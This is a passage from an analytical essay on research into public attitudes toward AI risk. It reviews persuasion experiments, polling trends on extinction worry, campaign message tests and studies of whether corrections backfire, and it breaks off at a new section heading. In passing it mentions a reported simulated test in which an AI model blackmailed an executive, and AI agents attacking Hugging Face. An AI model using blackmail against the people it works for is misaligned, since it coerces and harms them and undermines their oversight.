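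The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates of the risk, which is surprising because campaigners use it often. This is probably because it included a typical expert estimate of about 5%, while participants' initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to worry less. The same argument might alarm someone who starts at 1%, so its effect should depend on what the audience already believes.

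In some rounds of the poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants in those rounds, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If moves up and down were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries. But the sample was small and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so the result justifies little more than testing how rebuttals work.

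### Eight pages of bad news

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts and a larger sample to test whether humanlike wording, such as "how they think", affects people's opinions of AI. They analysed the answers of 815 Americans with no background in computer science, who each read seven or eight pages and passed a comprehension test. Most read neutral explanations of chatbots or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The humanlike wording made practically no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes.

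To check that one session could change people's minds, the researchers gave 97 people a packet about AI's dangers instead. The packet contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive.

These readers' answers clearly changed on only two of the 13 outcomes. On five-point scales, their view of AI's effect on society became 0.40 points less favourable, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which state how many times more likely the data are if the packet had an effect than if it had none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Both changes were therefore almost certainly real, but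 they were smaller than half a point, which the researchers treat as a small but meaningful effect.

Fear of losing control over AI, the outcome closest to existential risk, did not appear to rise. Agreement with statements about it fell by 0.14, which the researchers classed as inconclusive. A change in the questions probably explains the fall. Before reading, participants responded to mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions, and afterwards to much stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among those who had read about the dangers.

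Hou and colleagues assigned the packets randomly, so comparing the groups removes this problem. The table uses their published averages.

| Outcome (five-point scale) | Change after the danger packet | Average change after the other four packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
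| View of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |

On this comparison, the packet did make people more worried about losing control. The difference is only 0.21 when measured against the chatbot packets alone, perhaps because those packets also mentioned that nobody fully understands how the models work. A before-and-after study without a comparison group can evidently hide an effect as well as exaggerate one.

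### Do newcomers move more?

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied was more like a long podcast than a survey. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI would threaten human survival. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

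Estimates of existential risk rose overall, even though the audience heard counterarguments. This seems to conflict with the AI Impacts poll, but Soares was there to answer the objections, and people who attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be unusually open to the book's argument.

The average shifts differed greatly with how much people had already heard about the subject.

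| Heard about AI risk before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

(The one remaining person had heard nothing before, and raised their estimate.)

The averages look more precise than they are because participants chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. A move from 59% to 61% counted as 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% counted as no change. The nine newcomers who moved shifted by 20 points on average, which is one step in the middle of the scale. The experts' average change of −4 points comes from two people who moved down by an average of 20 points. If one of them had not moved, the change would probably have been about −2.

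Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Well-read people may have settled views for reasons unrelated to repetition, such as having found an objection they think is decisive. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to appreciate the counterarguments. The survey also asked about earlier exposure only after the event, so someone who had just changed their mind might have decided in retrospect that they had known only "a little" beforehand.

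The sample is another reason for doubt. Only 89 of about 180 attendees could be matched across both surveys. Another 40 answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. Soares was both speaker and author. This matters less for the counts, which came from an anonymous poll, than for the choices about how to analyse them. For example, the significance tests were one-sided, testing for a fall among experts and a rise in every other group. The overall rise is strong enough to pass a stricter test, but the comparison between groups is best treated as a hypothesis.

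Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes a 2016 experiment that found a modest effect. Scott Alexander assigned blog readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth dates. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Average concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The groups that read about AI ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group, but the differences among the four AI essays were not significant.

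Concern rose by 0.8 points among the roughly 1,000 participants who knew only a little about AI risk, compared with 0.5 among all participants. Alexander did not think the difference meant much. People who knew less also tended to think the subject less important (r = 0.47 between knowledge and importance). At Harvard there was no such link before the talk, perhaps because people who knew little and cared little did not attend.

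Alexander's readers were not typical either, and the experiment is old. They most doubted that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 and that it could become superintelligent within a year. People who have since watched AI improve for a decade would start with different views.

If the Harvard pattern holds, a good talk might move Ruth, who has already heard 26 weekly podcasts, by about three points, and her neighbour, who has heard almost nothing, by twelve.

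### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Natasha Lennard and other critics say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first experiment had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans that June.

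Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophic risks, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that only their content differed. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

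The table shows how extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-values correct for the large number of tests (Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance). By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
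| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

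The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. If ratings on the five-point scale have a typical standard deviation of about 1.2, Cohen's d is a little over 0.2, which is small by the usual rule of thumb.

Six of the seven estimates for present harms are above zero, whereas the distraction claim implies they should be below it. The exception is the −0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. The third experiment was larger, and its participants answered questions about every harm on the list instead of one chosen at random, so its measure should be more reliable. Its 95% interval for the effect on impact, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40. This is consistent with a slight distraction effect, but not with one as large as the second experiment's estimate.

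Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. Similarly, climate research found that the arrival of COVID-19 barely changed how serious people thought climate change was.

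The critics can reply that they mainly worried about the limited attention of newspapers and legislatures, not about readers' opinions. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so their experiments could not show whether extinction stories displace other stories. Researchers could study this by counting articles and hearings before and after a prominent warning.

The experiments make it much less plausible that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation, which is one version of the complaint. But the experiments tested five headlines in one sitting, and three years of such headlines could have a different effect.

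### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Campaigners face a related choice about which danger to mention first. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

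Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well and were the most consistent, with little difference between the three. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last of the six themes for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people cannot rate everything highly. But it doesn't measure how much each message would change people's behaviour. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 11. If everyone could sense that small difference, they would always choose the jobs message, and the extinction message would look like a failure even though it was nearly as effective.

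Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could change a theme's average considerably. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which the speaker described an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to the middle of the scale. Different extinction messages might also have done better, though they would have had to score much higher to match the jobs messages.

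Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death. They argue that a message as stark as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches attention and then makes most people defensive. The experiments on belief do not fit this explanation well, because extinction material usually raised concern. A simpler explanation is that people may believe a warning about extinction but feel that a threat to their own job is a better reason to act this week.

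People in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. People who choose the jobs message in a survey may therefore not go on to write to a representative. The researchers have a stake in the result, so an independent replication would be valuable.

More recent work suggests that campaigners can still talk about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026. The firm found that both liberals and conservatives responded well to an argument for safety rules that began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. The argument then moved to OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and finally to future catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues ran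 their test before the Hugging Face attack, so they had no recent event to link job losses to future catastrophe.

A dial test records how much people like a message from moment to moment, but a well-liked message doesn't necessarily change beliefs. A better test would randomly assign people to read about different harms and then measure what they are willing to do. Social Change Lab ran a preregistered trial of this kind with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* discusses the trial and questions whether catastrophe is the best way to introduce AI risk.

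Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners who mention extinction alongside other AI risks will not make their audience care much less about those other risks.

### How long does the effect last?

The 2016 blog experiment seems to be the only one on AI risk that surveyed its participants again later. After a month, about two-thirds of the increase in concern remained, and every group that had read about AI was still more concerned than the placebo group. But by one reader's count, only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second. Those who returned may have been the ones who found the subject interesting, and some had probably read more about AI in the meantime.

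That effect faded slowly compared with the effects of other persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with a chatbot remained after a month. In the climate experiment that compared one message with three, only 32% of a single message's effect remained after a week. A long essay may simply have a more lasting effect than a short message.

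The rate of decay limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose a reader sees one essay a month, each essay raises their concern by 0.5 points, and two-thirds of the accumulated increase survives to the next month. The total increase is 0.83 points after the second essay and 1.06 after the third, but it can never exceed 1.5, because at that level the reader would lose as much concern each month as they gain. If only 40% survives, the limit is about 0.83. Both limits are generous, since the calculation treats the tenth essay as being as effective as the first and ignores the possibility that the reader tires of the subject.

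Nobody has checked whether real readers behave like this. Participants in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues saw each message more than three times on average, but in one sitting, and the analysis ranked the messages without comparing third readings with first ones. Hou and colleagues say that humanlike wording might matter more when people encounter it repeatedly, and recommend studying longer exposure.

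The nearest recent experiment was about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants unknowingly got a chatbot instructed to argue against their view of basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In a separate survey experiment, one open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

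If we again assume a bell curve, a random person from the covertly persuaded group would be further along than a random person from the comparison group about 51 times in 100. After the open conversation, this would happen about 60 times in 100.

The difference arose mainly because basic income seldom came up. Participants spent eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot but had few persuasive conversations, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people hear an argument repeatedly. Ruth's podcast guests make their case openly for an hour, which is more like the single conversation. Most people encounter AI risk as a passing remark or a headline they scroll past, and may hear very little argument even over months. An experiment on repeated AI warnings would have to count the arguments each person heard as well as the weeks they spent in the study.

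## Have years of AI warnings made the public more worried or more weary?

Outside the laboratory, people have been hearing warnings about AI for more than three years, and opinion polls are the best record of how their views have changed. Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023 and have mostly stayed that way. Their concern about extinction dipped in 2024 but was back near its 2023 level by spring 2026. Pollsters have mostly asked about weariness with other things, so it is harder to tell whether people are weary of the warnings.

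Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend. Our World in Data says comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare because most surveys measure it at only one point in time.

### General concern jumped once

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports one of the longest series of survey results. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The latest round, in June 2026, had 3,488 participants and a margin of error of 1.8 points. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

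| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The whole increase in public concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on AI risk. A change in the survey question's wording cannot explain the increase, because Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists different wording only for 2021.

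Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The fall might reflect weariness, but Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) casts doubt on that explanation, reporting that negative views grew in every age group between 2025 and 2026. The share of all Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

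Other repeated polls also point to stable or rising concern. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, 68% of Americans were worried about increased use of AI in 2023 and 73% in June 2026, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Research!America asked people four times between August 2023 and January 2026 whether AI was a benefit or a risk, and the share choosing "risk" grew. Fewer people said they were not sure, so some of the increase may have come from people making up their minds.

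Britain had a similar jump. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival. In September 2026, after a week of new warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was growing again.

### Worry about extinction fell and came back

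The polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) put the question to a very large sample that April, and the firm repeated it in November. The later figures come from MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *AI* (2026).

| Survey | People | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
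| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

With samples of about 1,100 people, chance can produce a gap of up to about five points between two rounds. The nine-point rise from late 2024 to spring 2026 is therefore almost certainly real. The one-point difference between the first and last rounds could easily be due to chance.

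The fall in 2024 could have come from people tiring of the warnings, from a false alarm effect after no catastrophe followed the warnings of 2023, or from other news taking over in an election year. The recovery is evidence against lasting weariness, because the warnings continued in 2025. *AI 2027*, for example, appeared that April, between the survey rounds that recorded 37% and 43%.

The comparison with 2023 is less reliable than the trend since 2024. In April 2023 the question came third in a three-question poll, according to YouGov. In 2026 it followed questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons and whether to trust AI with deadly force, which could have made people more worried. The rounds since late 2024 seem to have used similar long questionnaires, so their results are easier to compare.

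"Concerned" also combines belief and fear, which repetition could affect separately. Ruth's belief rose while her fear fell, but she might have told YouGov she was "somewhat concerned" in both June and December, and the poll would have recorded no change.

### How much the wording matters

Four 2026 survey questions about AI or technology ending humanity had very different results. The lowest figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The highest comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked about technology in general.

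| Poll | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% say likely |
| YouGov, February–March | Will a technology cause the end of the human race? | 41% concerned |
| YouGov, March–April | Will AI cause the end of the human race? | 45% concerned |
| Quinnipiac, September | Could future AI systems potentially threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |

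People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire, so a question about likelihood gets a lower figure than one about concern. "Could potentially threaten" is also much easier to agree with than "will cause".

The share of people who worry that AI will end humanity is four points higher than the share who worry that some technology will, which is slightly illogical because AI is a technology. The gap may be chance, but naming a specific danger could also make it easier to imagine.

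Part of the gap between the YouGov and Quinnipiac results comes from the answer options. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 18% chose "not sure", whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding the unsure respondents would raise YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%. Quinnipiac ran its poll after the July attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so some of the remaining gap could be a real increase.

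The 2023 polls differed in the same way, though. That May, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). YouGov's figure the month before was 46%. Most of the apparent rise from YouGov's 46% in 2023 to Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 could be due to differences in wording.

Poll results depend partly on whether people can choose a middle option. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes toward AI. Only 9% of people were positive in the Pew and Gallup polls, which offered an answer in between. In Quinnipiac's March poll, which asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% were positive. All five surveys still found more negative than positive views.

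Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so its trend is more reliable than its exact percentages. If the panel overstates concern by five points every time, the rises and falls will still be right.

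### Many want regulation, but few put AI first

Support for regulation is broad. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated and 4% wanted less regulation. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in October.

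As single readings, these figures cannot show whether the warnings raised support. People may also want regulation because of jobs, deepfakes or children's safety.

Salience is much lower. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. In the same poll, 25% of voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not rank AI as an important issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no bearing on whether voters treated AI as a priority.

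Some voters may have said "likely" without thinking much about it. Others may have meant it but see nothing a politician could do. Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical to people until they notice AI affecting their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

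### Did three years of warnings fail to mobilise anyone?

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced mass mobilisation, and that campaigners should therefore begin with other harms. They relied on the message test and salience survey described earlier, and on Google Trends data from August 2021 to September 2025.

Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low overall. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. At the same time, searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply and searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly.

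The data suggest that people were more curious about one family's tragedy than about a summit of governments, but they are poor evidence about mobilisation, as Trippenbach and colleagues partly acknowledge. Google Trends shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a big spike for one phrase makes the others look flat. Someone worried about extinction might also search for "superintelligence" or the title of a book.

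People search for things they want to know more about, so a claim that everyone has heard many times may attract few searches even if most people believe it. The weak response to the summit could mean that extinction was no longer news, that people were tired of hearing about it, or that they found a diplomatic meeting dull.

The claim that concern was not growing is also out of date. It was a fair reading of YouGov's polls up to March 2025, but the next round showed a six-point rise. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported another increase. By then the heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and Axios' *The AI perception bubble* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on more advanced systems.

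These events weaken the argument but don't refute it. People can express concern in a poll or view Jacob Coxon's resignation post without mobilising. According to Axios, Sanders complained that companies were ignoring the effects on workers and society, which is close to the approach Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. The revival of interest also followed a real incident. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain in June, worried that only a crisis would make voters treat AI as important.

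The low salience figures from 2025 and June 2026 support the narrower conclusion that extinction warnings had not made AI a leading political issue by then. Figures on donations, membership and letters to representatives would measure mobilisation better than search data. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves suggest the first two.

### Weary of what?

Plenty of evidence shows that people are tired of AI products, but it doesn't show that they are tired of warnings about AI. In a Gartner survey cited by Axios, half of American consumers preferred brands that keep generative AI out of their advertising and other content. Among Gen Z and millennials, 57% said generative AI had made content worse. YouGov (2026) found in February that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI. Someone who is sick of AI-written adverts may be glad to hear a warning about AI.

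Other people are tired of the pace of change. According to the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% of Americans say the world is moving too fast for them to keep up. In spring 2026, YouGov asked people how they felt about advances in AI and let them pick several answers. Far more chose "cautious" (54%) or "concerned" (47%) than "overwhelmed" (14% overall, 20% of women and 8% of men) or "indifferent" (11%). Of these answers, "indifferent" is the closest to tuning out, but people who have never paid attention to AI may be indifferent too.

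The share of respondents who are "not at all concerned" about extinction is another indirect sign. In YouGov's polls, it rose from 17% in April 2023 to 23% that November, then fell to 16% by spring 2026. If three years of warnings had made large numbers of people dismissive, that share should have grown.

Researchers could measure fatigue directly by adapting the message fatigue questionnaire to warnings about AI, and then to claims that the danger is hype. They should ask separately whether people think the warnings are exaggerated, because someone can think so without being tired of them, and an AI safety researcher may be exhausted by warnings they fully believe.

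### Why the trends cannot isolate repetition

Too many other things changed while the warnings were spreading to isolate their effect. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), so many people now judge AI partly from experience. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the period when their general concern rose most.

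Job fears do not fully explain the recovery in concern about extinction. Between August 2024 and June 2025, as that concern started to recover, the share of American workers who told YouGov that AI would reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%.

Politics also influences concern about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives.

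A rise in public concern could conceal weariness. Suppose, hypothetically, that concern goes from 36% to 45% in 18 months, and that this change is the sum of each cause's separate effect.

| Cause | If warnings persuade | If warnings weary people |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | +2 | +6 |
| Fear for jobs | +2 | +4 |
| Incidents | +1 | +3 |
| Repeated warnings | +4 | −4 |
| **Total change** | **+9** | **+9** |

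A poll would record the same nine points in both cases. Flat trends are no easier to interpret. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll and 53% in September, despite the Hugging Face attack and the executives' warnings. The new warnings may have had no effect, or worry and weariness may have offset each other. Most likely, a question about daily life is a poor measure of changes in worry about extinction.

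More frequent polls would help only a little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions in two rounds in 2026, and the National AI Opinion Monitor had completed three rounds by August, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Both finished their latest round before September. Another round could show how opinion changed over the autumn, but it could not separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the incidents that prompted them.

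### A panel that could

To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers need people who live through the same events but hear different numbers of warnings. They could recruit a random sample of adults, measure their views and send everyone a weekly email with three short news items for a year. A control group would get no items about AI. An early group would get one AI warning a week from the start, and a late group would get the same from the seventh month. A fourth group would get a weekly reply to the warnings, such as the claim that they are marketing.

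| Extra warnings received by the end of | Control group | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Month 7 | 0 | 30 | 4 |
| Month 12 | 0 | 52 | 26 |

The most useful comparison is in month 7, when people in the early and late groups have just read the same warning in the same week, with the same AI models on sale and the same politicians in the news. If the early group is more tired or less willing to act, the 26 earlier warnings are the likely reason.

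Detecting a four-point difference in the share of people who are concerned, such as 45% versus 49%, would take about 2,400 people per group. If people's first and last answers correlate at about 0.7, adjusting for the first answers would cut that to roughly 1,250. Four groups would then need 5,000 people at the end of the study, or 7,500 at the start if a third dropped out.

The researchers would have to record who opened the emails but compare the whole groups as assigned, because the people who keep opening them are probably the most interested. Some participants in each group should answer questions only at the beginning and end, in case the monthly surveys themselves are tiring. The researchers couldn't stop the control group from hearing about AI elsewhere, so the study would measure the effect of extra warnings on people who have already heard some.

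An unexpected incident would make the study more informative. If an AI agent caused serious damage in the fifth month, participants in every group would read about it, and the researchers could check whether those who had already received 20 warnings became more alarmed or less alarmed than the others.

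## Do rebuttals weaken opposing claims about AI risk or help them spread?

The fourth group in that study would read a weekly reply to the warnings. In experiments, rebuttals usually reduce belief in the claims they answer, though much of the effect fades within weeks. These results mostly dispel the concern that rebuttals strengthen the claims they answer, since a reply usually has to repeat what it denies and familiar claims seem truer. By that reasoning, writing "AI will not wipe out humanity" might help the warning, and answering the charge that AI risk is a distraction might help the charge. However, nearly all of the research concerns claims that can be shown to be false.

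### Why people feared that denials would backfire

A **familiarity backfire effect** occurs when a correction makes a false claim so familiar that people believe it more than they would have without the correction. The idea comes mainly from an unpublished 2007 study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, in which people read a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they misremembered many of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had not seen the flyer. Guides for journalists and teachers later advised against repeating a myth.

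A later test of the same flyer had the opposite result. The flyer reduced misconceptions more than a version that gave only the facts, according to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020). Lewandowsky had himself helped to spread the advice not to repeat myths.

Ecker and his co-authors then looked for the effect where it seemed most likely, among people who had never heard the false claim. They ran three experiments with 1,718 people, using obscure claims such as the true one that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Each correction repeated a claim and marked it "FALSE", with no explanation. They found a backfire after a week in the first experiment, but not in the second, which was much larger. The table shows how strongly people in the second experiment believed the false claims.

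| What people saw | Belief when tested at once | Belief a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tested once) | 4.29 | – |
| The claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| The correction only | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| The claim, then the correction | 1.92 | 3.82 |

After a week, people who had seen only the correction believed the claim about as much as people who had seen nothing, since the difference of 0.30 was not significant. The correction had lost most of its effect but had done no harm. True claims marked "TRUE" kept their advantage for the whole week. Familiarity probably explains the contrast, because it increases belief in a claim whether the claim was confirmed or corrected. People who worried about backfire were right about this effect but overestimated its size.

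In the third experiment, corrections still lowered belief after a week, except among people who had to read them while memorising complicated dot patterns. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, also failed to reproduce a backfire effect that another team had reported for vaccine myths.

A second kind of backfire supposedly occurs when people defend their political views. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction became more convinced that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, describe the largest attempt to replicate this effect. It tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections backfired.

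Poor measurement may have produced many of the early results. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 81% of reported backfires came from studies that measured belief with a single question. For example, a man who would normally rate a claim 3 out of 10 might tap 1 by mistake, then read a correction and rate the claim 2. He would seem to believe it more than before, even though the correction worked. Asking several questions reduces the effect of such mistakes, and studies that did so found backfires less often (8% compared with 37%).

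The standard advice has changed accordingly. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Cook and BaerbelW, 2020) tells communicators not to withhold a correction for fear that it will backfire, and adds that repeating a myth while refuting it can make the correction clearer.

### Two side effects that may be real

Distrust of the person issuing a correction is a better reason for caution. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, had 276 people read news reports, some of which contained suspicious-sounding denials. In one, a city spokesperson said that building a stadium had not caused the city's budget deficit. When people who had read a denial explained the events in their own words, they gave the denied cause more often than people who had read no denial. One wrote that officials were denying it, "so it is probably due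 to the sports arena". The same participants showed no such effect on rating scales, so the evidence is mixed.

Ruth's brother might respond this way to an AI company that denies its warnings are marketing or denies its newest model is dangerous. He wouldn't necessarily be making a mistake, because a denial from someone with a stake in the matter is weak evidence. Campaigners on either side would do better with a speaker the audience has no reason to suspect.

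The other side effect is on what people think everyone else believes. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa fact-checks of rumours about the 2024 Olympics, then questioned them again after the Games. Seeing a false rumour in a fact-check did not significantly increase people's belief in it (d = 0.048), but it made them slightly more likely to think that their fellow citizens believed it (d = 0.125). By the bell-curve calculation used earlier, someone who had seen the fact-check would give a higher estimate of public belief than someone who had not about 54 times in 100.

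A newsletter that rebuts "AI risk is a distraction" every week could therefore convince readers that most people accept the claim, even if those readers don't believe it themselves. Readers who think they are in the minority may then keep quiet about their own view.

### A corrected claim can still shape reasoning

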